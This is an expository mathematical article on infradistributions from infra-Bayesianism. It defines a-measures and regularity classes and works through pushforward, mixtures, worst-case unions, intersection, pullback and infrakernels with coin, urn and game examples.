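# Composing infradistributions: pushforwards, infrakernels, products and the monad

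## What an infradistribution is

An infradistribution generalises a probability distribution to represent the beliefs of an agent that can put probabilities on only some of what it does not know. While a probability distribution gives every quantity an expected value, an infradistribution gives it, roughly, the lowest expected value that fits what the agent knows. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, introduced the concept in 2020 as the basic object of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making. One can push infradistributions through functions, chain them across several stages and join them into beliefs about many things at once, much as one does with probability distributions, but only some of the familiar rules still hold.

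### A coin of uncertain bias

Suppose all that anyone knows about a coin is that its chance of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Nobody has grounds for weighting one value in that range above another. This is Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight: ignorance that does not come with odds attached. A bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the worst-case rule values it at 0.4. The opposite bet is also worth 0.4. But someone who holds both bets receives 1 however the coin lands, so the pair is worth 1, which is more than 0.4 + 0.4. No single probability distribution behaves like this, because expectations under one distribution always add up. For a payoff of a on heads and c on tails, the general formula is

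min over p in [0.4, 0.6] of pa + (1 − p)c = 0.6·min(a, c) + 0.4·max(a, c).

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the post that opens Appel and Kosoy's account of the theory, uses the name Murphy for whatever force picks the worst case. Murphy is only a way of talking about the minimum in the formula. He chooses p after seeing the payoff, but he does not choose how the coin lands, so the bet on heads is worth 0.4 even though its worst outcome is 0.

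Beliefs like this one predate infra-Bayesianism. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it contains its limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Its lower expectation of a payoff is the smallest expected value that any member gives. On a finite space, the lower expectation determines the set. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives the formula, in which the members are exactly the distributions whose expectation is at least the lower expectation for every payoff. For the coin, the two bets are enough to recover the interval, because they require both p and 1 − p to be at least 0.4. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, use the same kind of coin in a programming language, as a flip whose weight the program leaves free.

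### Why Kosoy and Appel wanted such beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a full account of how its environment behaves, and a probability for each. The strongest guarantees for such agents assume realizability, which means that the true environment is on the list. Without realizability, the agent's predictions can be poor. For example, suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start, and the tosses come up 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The agent's forecast tracks the observed frequency of heads, which keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. At the end of each long run, the agent gives odds of about two to one that the next toss will match the run, but the other side then comes up for a run twice as long.

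Diffractor and Vanessa argue that an agent in the real world normally can't compute any hypothesis that fully describes its environment, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents more complex than it is. Their remedy is a hypothesis that specifies one property and leaves the rest open. For example, "every other bit is a 0" corresponds to a closed convex set of distributions over infinite bit sequences, which agree on the zeros but differ on everything else. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value of its policy. This guarantee is the main reason for using the worst case, since a best-case value gives no lower bound on the expected reward.

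Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent on this plan in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) than classical reinforcement learning agents. The problems were tiny, with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

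### Why a set of distributions is not enough

A credal set is enough until the agent observes something, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a game. The agent sees a fair coin land and must then say "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to them. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

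Saying "tails" on tails raises the reward in COPY and doesn't lower it in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to choose what to say on heads. Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that shows has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent plans to say "tails" whichever side shows because that policy has the better worst case.

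If the coin comes up heads, ordinary conditioning rules out neither environment, because heads had probability one half in both. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its own plan.

Conditioning discarded the reward from the branch where the coin showed tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds those amounts back and gives the surviving branch its original weight of one half, saying "heads" scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before conditioning, so the agent keeps its original plan.

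So each possibility needs a second entry, a number b that stores the value of the branches that observation has ruled out. This number distinguishes infradistributions from credal sets. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published a version of the update rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions and without the stored number.

### The definition, in two forms

An a-measure, where the "a" stands for "affine", combines a measure m on a space X with a nonnegative number b, and is written (m, b). A measure here is like a probability distribution, except that its total weight can be any finite nonnegative number. The a-measure assigns a function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. It often helps to write m as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution and λ is the total weight. The value is then λ times the expectation of f under μ, plus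 b.

In the game, after heads, let X be the set of two points, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and let f be what a given reply earns at each point. The agent's belief comes from two a-measures, one with weight 0.5 on COPY and b = 0.5, and the other with weight 0.5 on REVERSE HEADS and b = 0.25.

In its set form, an infradistribution is a closed, convex set H of a-measures whose measures all lie inside one compact set. (A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.) Whenever H contains (m, b), it also contains every (m, b′) with b′ larger than b. Including these pairs changes no value, since Murphy would always choose the smaller b, but it picks out one standard set among the many that behave alike. H is also normalised, meaning it contains an a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1, and none with λ + b below 1.

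The functional form keeps only the values that Murphy leaves the agent:

h(f) = inf of m(f) + b, over all (m, b) in H.

A functional h on the bounded continuous functions on X is an infradistribution if it meets these conditions:

1. It is monotone: if f′ is at least f everywhere, then h(f′) ≥ h(f).
2. It is concave: h(qf + (1 − q)f′) ≥ q·h(f) + (1 − q)·h(f′) for every q between 0 and 1. The two bets on the coin are a case of this.
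3. It is normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for constant functions.
4. It is Lipschitz: some fixed number L bounds the change in h by L times the largest change in the function.
5. A compact set almost determines it. For every ε > 0 there is a compact part of X such that, if f and f′ agree there, h(f) and h(f′) differ by at most ε times the largest gap between f and f′.

The fifth condition holds automatically when X is compact, so it can be ignored on a finite space. The usual setting is a Polish space, meaning a space that admits a metric in which it contains all its limits and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The natural numbers, the real line and the infinite bit sequences all qualify. Total ignorance about a natural number, h(f) = inf of f(n) over all n, meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth. Compact sets of natural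 numbers are finite, and changing the constant function 1 to 0 outside any finite set, however large, drops h from 1 to 0. Total ignorance is therefore an infradistribution over a finite set but not over the natural numbers.

Each form determines the other. Given h, H consists of exactly the a-measures with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f, which is the condition used to recover a credal set, with b added. Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence LF-duality, after Legendre and Fenchel. It allows us to write a proof in whichever form is easier.

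Most of H is redundant. Only its minimal a-measures matter, which are those whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the corners of the set of minimal a-measures, as one stores a polygon by its vertices.

### Four named classes

Many theorems hold only for infradistributions with extra regularity. Each of the main classes can be described in terms of either h or the minimal a-measures (λμ, b).

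| Class | Condition on h | Minimal a-measures |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for every a ≥ 0 | b = 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz | h changes by no more than the largest change in f | λ ≤ 1 |
| C-additive | h(c) = c for every constant c; equivalently, h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 |
| Crisp | h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c for every a ≥ 0 and constant c | λ = 1 and b = 0 |

Crisp infradistributions are the same as credal sets, and the coin is an example. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, a mathematics wiki, describes infradistributions as generalising credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. Every crisp infradistribution is C-additive, and every C-additive one is 1-Lipschitz. An infradistribution that is both homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz must be crisp, because homogeneity gives b = 0, the 1-Lipschitz condition gives λ ≤ 1, and λ + b cannot be less than 1, so λ = 1.

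Subtracting 0.25 from each b and then doubling everything normalises the game's two a-measures and gives h(f) = min(f(COPY) + 0.5, f(REVERSE HEADS)). This belief is C-additive because both a-measures now have λ = 1, but it is not crisp because the COPY term still has an offset of 0.5.

A weight λ below 1 can naturally be read as a probability 1 − λ that the draw from μ never takes place. Weights above 1 are harder to interpret, but updating produces them. Suppose two distributions give an observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and the agent assigns no value to the branches where the observation fails. These probabilities become the weights, and normalisation multiplies both by 100 to raise the smaller to 1, which makes the larger 50. The resulting belief is homogeneous but far from 1-Lipschitz.

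Two other classes are less common than these four. An infradistribution is cohomogeneous if λ + b = 1 at every minimal point, as if the agent received a reward of 1 whenever the draw did not happen. It is sharp if h(f) is the minimum of f over some compact set of points, so Murphy can choose any point in that set, unconstrained by probabilities.

### Two conventions that vary between sources

Kosoy and Appel first defined h only on continuous functions from compact spaces to [0, 1]. This is enough for decision problems, because any bounded utility function can be rescaled to fit, and normalising h at the constant functions 0 and 1 is natural when those are the worst and best possible functions. They later defined h on all bounded continuous functions, including those with negative values. Intersections of beliefs and distances between beliefs behave better in this version, and its set form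 needs only a-measures, whereas the set form of the [0, 1] version also includes pairs whose measure is partly negative.

Some theorems depend on which functions h acts on. For functions f from {heads, tails} to [0, 1] with payoffs a and b, let h(f) be their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), or 0 if both are 0. This h satisfies every condition on the list, and h(c) = c for every constant c. But h(f + c) can differ from h(f) + c. The payoffs 0 and 0.5 have value 0, and adding 0.5 to each gives 0.5 and 1, which have value 2/3 rather than 1/2. If h acts on all bounded continuous functions and satisfies the conditions, then h(c) = c for every constant c implies h(f + c) = h(f) + c. Theorems about infinitely repeated transitions use this property, so they need different assumptions in the two settings. From here on, h acts on all bounded continuous functions unless stated otherwise.

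The other convention is the direction of the ordering. h′ ranks above h when h′(f) ≥ h(f) for every f, or equivalently when the set H′ lies inside H, so higher means more informative. Learning that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55 shrinks the set and raises the value of the bet on heads from 0.4 to 0.45. Among crisp beliefs over a compact space, single probability distributions are at the top and total ignorance is at the bottom.

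The order used here puts smaller sets at the top, as does Appel's work on domain theory, a branch of mathematics that models computation. Kosoy prefers the reverse order because it agrees with the usual symbols of lattice theory. Believing that one of h₁ and h₂ is right, without assigning probabilities to them, means giving f the value min(h₁(f), h₂(f)). This belief is the infimum of h₁ and h₂ in the order used here and their supremum in Kosoy's.

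## Pushforward, pullback, mixture and worst-case union

A belief about the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn determines a belief about whether it will be red. Pushforward derives the second belief from the first, and pullback turns a belief about whether the ball will be red into one about its colour. Mixture, worst-case union and intersection combine several beliefs about the same question.

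### Pushforward along a function

Take a continuous function g from X to Y and a belief h over X. A payoff f on Y is also a payoff on X, because each input x earns f(g(x)). The pushforward of h along g gives f the value that h gives to this payoff on X:

g∗(h)(f) = h(f∘g).

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the rest are green or blue, with at least 15 of each. The next ball is red with probability 1/3 and green with a probability somewhere from 1/6 to 1/2, so a payoff f on the three colours has the value

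h(f) = f(red)/3 + min(f(green), f(blue))/2 + max(f(green), f(blue))/6.

If g records only whether the ball is red, a payoff of a for red and c for anything else is worth a/3 + c/2 + c/6, or a/3 + 2c/3. The pushforward is an ordinary probability distribution, because the only ignorance was about green versus blue, which g doesn't distinguish. If g records only whether the ball is green, the ignorance remains, and the probability of "yes" ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

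On the set side, pushforward replaces each pair (m, b) with (g∗m, b). The measure g∗m gives each part of Y the weight that m gives to the inputs in X that g sends there. Since (g∗m)(f) = m(f∘g), the new pairs give the same minimum as the formula above. They already form a standard set in the sense used here. In the version where payoffs must lie in [0, 1], the new set may lack some of the standard set's partly negative measures if g misses part of Y, and one then has to add them.

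The result meets all five conditions on an infradistribution:

- Raising f raises f∘g, so the pushforward is monotone.
- Composing a mixture of two payoffs with g gives the same mixture of the composed payoffs, so concavity carries over.
- A constant function composed with g is the same constant, which gives normalisation.
- The largest gap between f∘g and f′∘g is at most the largest gap between f and f′, so any Lipschitz bound for h also works for g∗(h).
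- If a compact set C almost determines h, then g(C) almost determines g∗(h). A continuous function sends compact sets to compact sets, and payoffs that agree on g(C) agree on C once composed with g.

Pushforward changes neither the total weight λ of an a-measure nor its b, so it preserves all four main classes. It turns the sharp belief for C, under which Murphy can choose any point of C, into the sharp belief for g(C).

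Pushing forward in two steps gives the same result as doing it in one. If k is a continuous function from Y to another space, then

(k∘g)∗(h)(f) = h(f∘k∘g) = g∗(h)(f∘k) = k∗(g∗(h))(f).

Pushforward along the identity function leaves every belief unchanged. Since pushforward also preserves composition, it is a functor, and every monad includes a functor. When X is a product of two spaces and g keeps only one coordinate, the pushforward is the counterpart of a marginal distribution. When the output is uncertain given the input, an infrakernel replaces g and has its own version of pushforward.

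### Mixing beliefs with known odds or none

Suppose a dealer has two coins. The first has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The dealer picks a coin out of our sight and tosses it. Our beliefs about the toss should depend on what we know about how the dealer picks the coin.

If the dealer picks by rolling a fair die, each coin has probability 1/2, and the right belief is a mixture. For a known distribution ζ over beliefs h₁, h₂ and so on, the mixture gives f the average value

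ζ₁·h₁(f) + ζ₂·h₂(f) + …

A bet on heads is worth 0.4 with the first coin and 0.1 with the second, so the even mixture values it at 0.25. A bet on tails is worth 0.4 with the first and 0.7 with the second, which average to 0.55, so the chance of heads is at most 0.45. The mixture is therefore the interval [0.25, 0.45], which contains every average of one point from the first set and one from the second. Murphy picks the bias of each coin but doesn't choose which coin the dealer tosses. The choice of one bias doesn't constrain the other, so the minimum of the average is the average of the minimums.

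If we know nothing about how the dealer picks, the right belief is the worst-case union, which gives f the smaller of h₁(f) and h₂(f). The bet on heads is now worth 0.1 and the bet on tails 0.4, so the chance of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.6.

| Belief about the toss | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second coin | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
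| Even mixture | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Worst-case union | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The set for the worst-case union is the convex hull of the two sets, the smallest convex set that contains both. It includes a 0.35 chance of heads, although neither coin can have that bias. Adding such values doesn't change the minimum expected payoff, because the expected payoff is linear in the chance of heads and so reaches its minimum at an end of the interval. A dealer who secretly randomised between coins at 0.6 and 0.1 could also produce an overall chance of 0.35.

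Letting Murphy choose ζ also gives the worst-case union, because the lowest weighted average of two numbers is the smaller one. The union therefore never assigns a payoff a higher value than a mixture of the same beliefs does. Infrakernels can handle the many real cases between a fixed mixture and the worst-case union, such as when the dealer picks the first coin with a probability known only to be between 0.5 and 0.7.

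Both operations preserve the four main classes, but only worst-case union also preserves sharpness. For example, certainty of heads and certainty of tails are both sharp. Their worst-case union is total ignorance about the toss, which is also sharp, while their even mixture is a fair coin, which isn't. Both operations commute with pushforward, so combining beliefs about colours and then asking about red gives the same result as asking about red first and then combining the answers.

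### Infinitely many beliefs

A mixture of infinitely many beliefs needs a finite average Lipschitz constant. If Lᵢ is the smallest Lipschitz bound for hᵢ, the sum of ζᵢ·Lᵢ must be finite. That sum is then a Lipschitz bound for the mixture. Its finiteness also ensures the fifth condition, because we can choose finitely many beliefs so that the rest together contribute arbitrarily little, and a finite union of compact sets is compact. Beliefs that are 1-Lipschitz always meet the requirement, since their average Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

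Without it, a mixture may not have finite values. On a space of two points x and y, let hᵢ(f) be the smaller of f(x) and 4ⁱ·f(y), for i = 1, 2, 3, …. Each hᵢ is an infradistribution with Lipschitz constant 4ⁱ. If hᵢ has probability 1/2ⁱ and the payoff f is 0 at x and −1 at y, then hᵢ(f) = −4ⁱ. This contributes −2ⁱ to the average, so the sum diverges to minus infinity.

Payoffs between 0 and 1 avoid this, because every value then lies between 0 and 1 too. But the mixture still has no Lipschitz bound. If a payoff is 1 at x and t at y, its value near t = 0 grows roughly like the square root of t, which is infinitely steep at 0. Kosoy and Appel's original definition allowed such a mixture, since it asked only for uniform continuity. (A functional is uniformly continuous if close enough payoffs always have close values, however steep the functional gets.)

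An infinite worst-case union does not weight its members by probability, so extreme members keep their full effect. It is an infradistribution if one Lipschitz bound works for all the beliefs and, for each ε, one compact set almost determines all of them. For example, the beliefs could be certainty that a number is 0, certainty that it is 1, and so on through the natural numbers. Any mixture of these is an ordinary distribution, but their worst-case union is total ignorance about a natural number, which fails the fifth condition.

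### Intersection

Mixture and worst-case union suit cases where one of several beliefs is right. If two beliefs are both right, we can combine them by intersecting their sets. For example, if one belief is that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is that it is between 0.5 and 0.8, then the chance is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the ordering used here, the intersection is the supremum of the two beliefs, meaning the least informative belief that is at least as informative as each.

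For the coin, the intersection gives each payoff the larger of its two values, but in general it can give a higher value. Suppose one report about a ball says only that red has a probability of at least 1/2, and another says only that green does. The only distribution consistent with both is half red and half green, so a bet that pays 1 on either colour is worth 1. Under either report alone, the bet is worth only 1/2, because the other half of the probability might be on blue.

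The correct formula also uses what the beliefs say about other payoffs:

sup of p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂), over all p, f₁ and f₂ with p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ ≤ f,

where p runs from 0 to 1. For the bet on red or green, let p be 1/2, let f₁ pay 2 on red alone and let f₂ pay 2 on green alone. Their average is exactly the bet. Each is worth 1 under its own belief, so the formula gives 1. Those payoffs of 2 would be off limits if all functions had to lie in [0, 1], and the same formula would then give only 1/2.

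An intersection fails to exist when the beliefs contradict each other. For example, the dealer's two coins have no intersection because [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3] share no value. With a-measures, normalisation can fail even when the sets overlap, because the overlap must contain one a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. On a space with a single point, where a payoff is just a number c, both h₁(c) = c and h₂(c) = min(2c, 1) are infradistributions. Their sets share only the a-measures with λ = 1 and b of at least 1/2, so none of them has b = 0, and the payoff 0 gets a value of at least 1/2. If the overlap meets both requirements, the other conditions follow. By compactness, an infinite family has an intersection whenever every finite part of it has one.

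Pushforward doesn't commute with intersection, because forgetting a detail can hide a contradiction. Suppose two beliefs about the color of a ball both give red probability 1/3, but one gives green a probability between 1/6 and 1/4 and the other gives it a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. Their intersection is empty. If we push both forward to the question of whether the ball is red, they become the same belief.

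If we think of beliefs as statements, intersection acts as "and" and worst-case union as "or". According to *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a later post that develops such a logic, "and" is not continuous in that logic. A small change in one belief can make a large change in an intersection. For example, the distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and a line segment inside it is a crisp belief. Two copies of the same segment intersect in the whole segment, but if we rotate one copy slightly about an endpoint, they intersect only at that endpoint.

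### Pullback

Suppose someone knows only that the next ball is red with probability 1/3, and wants a belief about all three colours that assumes nothing more. Pullback supplies one. Given a function g from inputs to outputs and a belief h over outputs, the pullback is the least informative belief over inputs whose pushforward is h. Its usual symbol is g^∗(h), with the star raised to distinguish it from the pushforward. Its formula is

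g^∗(h)(f) = sup of h(f′), over all f′ with f′∘g ≤ f.

Here f is a payoff on inputs, and f′ ranges over the payoffs on outputs that never exceed it. On a finite space, the best f′ gives each output the lowest payoff among the inputs that lead to it. So Murphy first does what h allows with the output and then picks the worst input that fits. For the urn, this gives

f(red)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(green), f(blue)),

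which leaves the split between green and blue completely open. The set form is simpler still: the pullback contains every a-measure over inputs whose pushforward lies in the set for h. One can also describe it as the worst-case union of all the beliefs that push forward to h.

The pullback needs two conditions. The first is that h depends only on outputs that g can produce, meaning that the image of g is a support of h. A support is a closed set such that h gives the same value to any two payoffs that agree on it. If h gave probability 1/2 to an output that g cannot produce, no belief over inputs could push forward to h. The formula would also fail, since f′ could be arbitrarily large at that output.

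The second condition is that g is proper, meaning that the inputs it sends into any compact set of outputs form a compact set. To see why this is needed, let g send every natural number to a single point, and let h be certainty about that point. The payoffs f′ are then constants, and the largest constant that never exceeds f is the infimum of f. The formula therefore gives total ignorance about a natural number, which isn't an infradistribution. No other choice of pullback would work, because for any infradistribution over the natural numbers that pushes forward to h, there is a less informative one that also pushes forward to h. When the input space is compact, as every finite space is, every continuous g is proper.

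Pulling a belief back and then pushing it forward returns the original belief. The pushforward gives a payoff f on outputs the value

g∗(g^∗(h))(f) = sup of h(f′), over all f′ with f′∘g ≤ f∘g.

This means that f′ is at most f at every output that g can produce. h depends only on a function's values at these outputs, so f itself achieves the supremum, which is h(f).

Pushing a belief forward and then pulling it back can lose information. The belief about the full urn includes the fact that there are at least 15 green balls, so it values a bet on green at 1/6. Pushing it forward to the question of whether the ball is red, and then pulling it back, gives the formula above, which values the same bet at 0. In general, the result is at or below the original in the ordering, because the pullback is the least informative belief with a given pushforward, and the original also has that pushforward.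 Nothing is lost if g is one-to-one, because every payoff on inputs is then also a payoff on outputs.

Pullback preserves all four main classes and sharpness. To form a joint belief, one can pull a belief about X and a belief about Y back to the space of pairs and intersect them, which yields the free product.

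## Infrakernels: transitions with both chance and ignorance

Suppose a coin toss decides who moves first in a game. If the coin lands heads, a certain player moves first and wins with a probability somewhere from 0.5 to 0.8. If it lands tails, she moves second and wins with a probability somewhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The rule that takes each side of the coin to a belief about the game is an infrakernel. In general, an infrakernel is a map K that assigns an infradistribution K(x) over a space Y to each point x of a space X, and that varies continuously enough with x. Here X is {heads, tails} and Y is {win, loss}. For a payoff f of a on a win and c on a loss,

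K(heads)(f) = min over p in [0.5, 0.8] of pa + (1 − p)c,

and K(tails)(f) is the same minimum over [0.1, 0.3].

Three familiar kinds of transition are special cases of infrakernels. An ordinary function g gives one output for each input, so K(x) is certainty that the output is g(x). A Markov kernel, the usual tool for random processes, gives a probability distribution for each input. A set-valued map gives a set of possible outputs without probabilities, so K(x) is the sharp belief for that set.

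| Kind of transition | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Certain win | Certain loss |
| Markov kernel | Wins with probability 0.6 | Wins with probability 0.2 |
| Set-valued map | Certain win | Win or loss, no odds |
| Infrakernel | Wins with probability 0.5 to 0.8 | Wins with probability 0.1 to 0.3 |

### Pushing a belief through an infrakernel

Given a belief h about the coin, K yields a belief about the game. For any payoff f on the result, K(x)(f) is what f is worth once the coin has landed on side x. These values form a payoff on the coin itself, which h can value:

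K∗(h)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f)).

The arrow notation stands for the function that takes each x to K(x)(f). If K comes from an ordinary function g, then K(x)(f) is f(g(x)), and the formula reduces to the pushforward along g.

Consider a bet that pays 1 if the player wins. It is worth 0.5 after heads and 0.1 after tails. If the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, Murphy picks 0.4, and the bet is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The opposite bet is worth 0.2 after heads and 0.7 after tails. Murphy now picks 0.6, which makes it worth 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. The player's chance of winning therefore lies between 0.26 and 0.6. Other beliefs about the coin give other ranges:

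| Belief about the coin | Bet on a win | Bet on a loss | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain heads | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Fair coin | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.55 |
| Heads with probability 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.26 to 0.6 |
| Total ignorance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

On the set side, Murphy first picks an a-measure (m, b) from H, then picks an a-measure (mₓ, bₓ) from K(x) for each x. His choices must stay bounded and depend measurably on x, so that the integrals exist. They produce a new a-measure over Y, whose measure is the sum of all the mₓ, weighted by m, and whose offset is b plus the sum of all the bₓ, weighted by m. The set for K∗(h) contains every a-measure that Murphy can build this way, along with their mixtures, limits and copies with larger offsets. If K is a Markov kernel, Murphy has no choice at the second stage, and each (m, b) leads to a single new a-measure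 with the same b.

If h and every K(x) belong to the same one of the four main classes, so does K∗(h). Sharpness also carries over when every K(x) is sharp, but a Markov kernel can turn a sharp h into a result that isn't sharp. For example, total ignorance about the coin is sharp, but pushing it through the Markov kernel in the first table gives a chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6, which isn't sharp.

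### Priors with uncertain weights

To express a Bayesian prior with an infrakernel, let X be the list of hypotheses and let K(i) be the belief that hypothesis i gives about the observations. If h is a known distribution ζ over the list, then

K∗(ζ)(f) = ζ₁·K(1)(f) + ζ₂·K(2)(f) + …,

which is the ordinary mixture. If h is a crisp infradistribution instead, the weights themselves are uncertain, and Kosoy and Appel call the result an infraprior.

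For example, suppose the dealer with two coins picks the first coin with a probability q known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. A bet on heads is worth 0.4 with the first coin and 0.1 with the second, so Murphy sets q to 0.5 and the bet is worth 0.25. A bet on tails is worth 0.4 with the first coin and 0.7 with the second, so he sets q to 0.7 and the bet is worth 0.49. No single value of q gives both values. The chance of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.51, a wider range than the even mixture's 0.25 to 0.45 and a narrower one than the worst-case union's 0.1 to 0.6.

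Uncertain weights also complicate learning. If the weights are known, the agent can update each hypothesis separately and multiply its weight by the observation's probability under that hypothesis, much as in Bayes' rule. The agent can't do this with an infraprior, because the worst weights depend on the bet.

Suppose a coin is either two-headed, with prior probability q between 0.5 and 0.75, or fair, and the first toss comes up heads. The agent holds a bet that pays 1 if the second toss comes up tails, and it assigns value 0 to the branches where the first toss came up tails. The prior probability of heads followed by tails is (1 − q)/4, which is at least 1/16. Normalisation divides this minimum by the lowest probability of heads on the first toss for any allowed q, which is 3/4, so the bet is worth 1/12. Applying Bayes' rule to each q separately would give a minimum of 1/14, but it would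 also rescale each q by a different amount, which can change which policy has the best worst case. Normalisation divides everything by the same number, so the agent keeps to its original plan.

### The three conditions

Any map from a finite space to infradistributions is an infrakernel, so the examples so far needed no checking. When X is infinite, the formula for K∗(h) can break down. The belief h acts only on bounded continuous functions, so x ↦ K(x)(f) has to be one whenever f is. Kosoy and Appel originally required three things of an infrakernel:

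1. **A common Lipschitz bound.** Some fixed number is a Lipschitz bound for every K(x).
2. **Pointwise convergence.** If the inputs xₙ converge to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every bounded continuous f.
3. **Shared compact almost-supports.** For every compact set C of inputs and every ε > 0, there is one compact set of outputs that almost determines K(x), to within ε, for every x in C.

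The first condition keeps x ↦ K(x)(f) bounded. It fails for the list of beliefs with Lipschitz constants 4ⁱ, whose mixture diverged under weights of 1/2ⁱ. The mixture would converge if the weights shrank like 1/8ⁱ, but an infrakernel has to work with every belief over X, including those whose weights shrink slowly, so it needs a uniform bound.

The second condition rules out jumps. For example, suppose a dial has settings from 0 to 1. At every setting x above 0, the player wins with probability x, but at 0 she is certain to win. Under total ignorance about the setting, Murphy can make her chance of winning as close to 0 as he likes, but never exactly 0. A bet on a win therefore has an infimum of 0 that no setting attains, so Murphy has no worst choice.

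The third condition stops relevant outputs from running off to infinity while the inputs stay in a compact set. Let X consist of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and let the outputs be the natural numbers. At input 0, the output is certain to be 0. At input 1/n, Murphy can choose output 0 for free or output n at a cost of n to himself:

K(1/n)(f) = min(f(0), f(n) + n).

Each of these beliefs is C-additive. For any bounded f, the penalty eventually exceeds anything Murphy could gain, so K(1/n)(f) equals f(0) once n is large, and the second condition holds. However, compact sets of natural numbers are finite, so for any compact set we can pick an n outside it. The payoff that is 0 everywhere and the payoff that is −M at n and 0 elsewhere agree on that set, but for M above n their values under K(1/n) are 0 and n − M. These values differ by M − n, while the payoffs differ by at most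 M. The ratio of these differences approaches 1 as M grows, so the finite set can't almost determine K(1/n).

If K meets all three conditions, K∗(h) is an infradistribution. Monotonicity and normalisation carry over. For concavity, the value K(x) assigns to a mixture of two payoffs is at least the mixture of their values, and applying h preserves this inequality because h is monotone and concave. Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of h and K gives a bound for K∗(h). For the fifth condition, some compact set C almost determines h, and a single compact set of outputs almost determines K(x) for every x in C. If two payoffs agree on those outputs, their values under K(x) nearly agree for x in C, and their values for x outside C hardly affect h.

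The special cases need less checking. An ordinary function only has to be continuous. A Markov kernel automatically meets the first condition, because every probability distribution is 1-Lipschitz, and the third follows from the second. The second is the standard requirement of Feller continuity, which says that the expected value of every bounded continuous payoff must vary continuously with x. For a set-valued map into compact sets, the set must vary continuously with x.

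### From three conditions to continuity

The three conditions seem to amount to continuity of K. To make this precise, Kosoy and Appel defined a distance between infradistributions h and h′. For every payoff f with a finite Lipschitz constant, they divided the difference between h(f) and h′(f) by the largest of 1, that Lipschitz constant and the largest absolute value of f. The distance is the supremum of these ratios. They showed that every bounded continuous map from X to □Y is an infrakernel, but the converse needed a fourth condition, which limits the influence of a-measures with very large b.

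A game shows why. At input 0 the player is certain to win. At input 1/n, Murphy can make her lose, but this adds n to her payoff, so K(1/n)(f) = min(f(win), f(loss) + n). With only two outputs, the third condition holds automatically, and the other two hold as before. But if the outputs are at distance 1 from each other and the payoff is 0 on a win and −M on a loss, with M > n, then its values under K(0) and K(1/n) differ by M − n. The distance between K(0) and K(1/n) divides this difference by M. For every n, the ratio approaches 1 as M grows, so K(1/n) never gets close to K(0).

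Appel's work on domain theory weakened the second condition to lower semicontinuity. This allows the value of a payoff to drop at a limit point but not to rise: if xₙ converges to x, then K(x)(f) is at most the lower limit of K(xₙ)(f). For example, a ball placed just to the left of the top of a ridge is certain to roll left, and one placed just to the right is certain to roll right. No belief about a ball at the top makes K satisfy pointwise convergence. Total ignorance satisfies lower semicontinuity, because under it every payoff is worth the lower of its values on the two sides. A fair coin flip violates it, because a bet on "left" would be worth 0.5 at the top but 0 just to the right.

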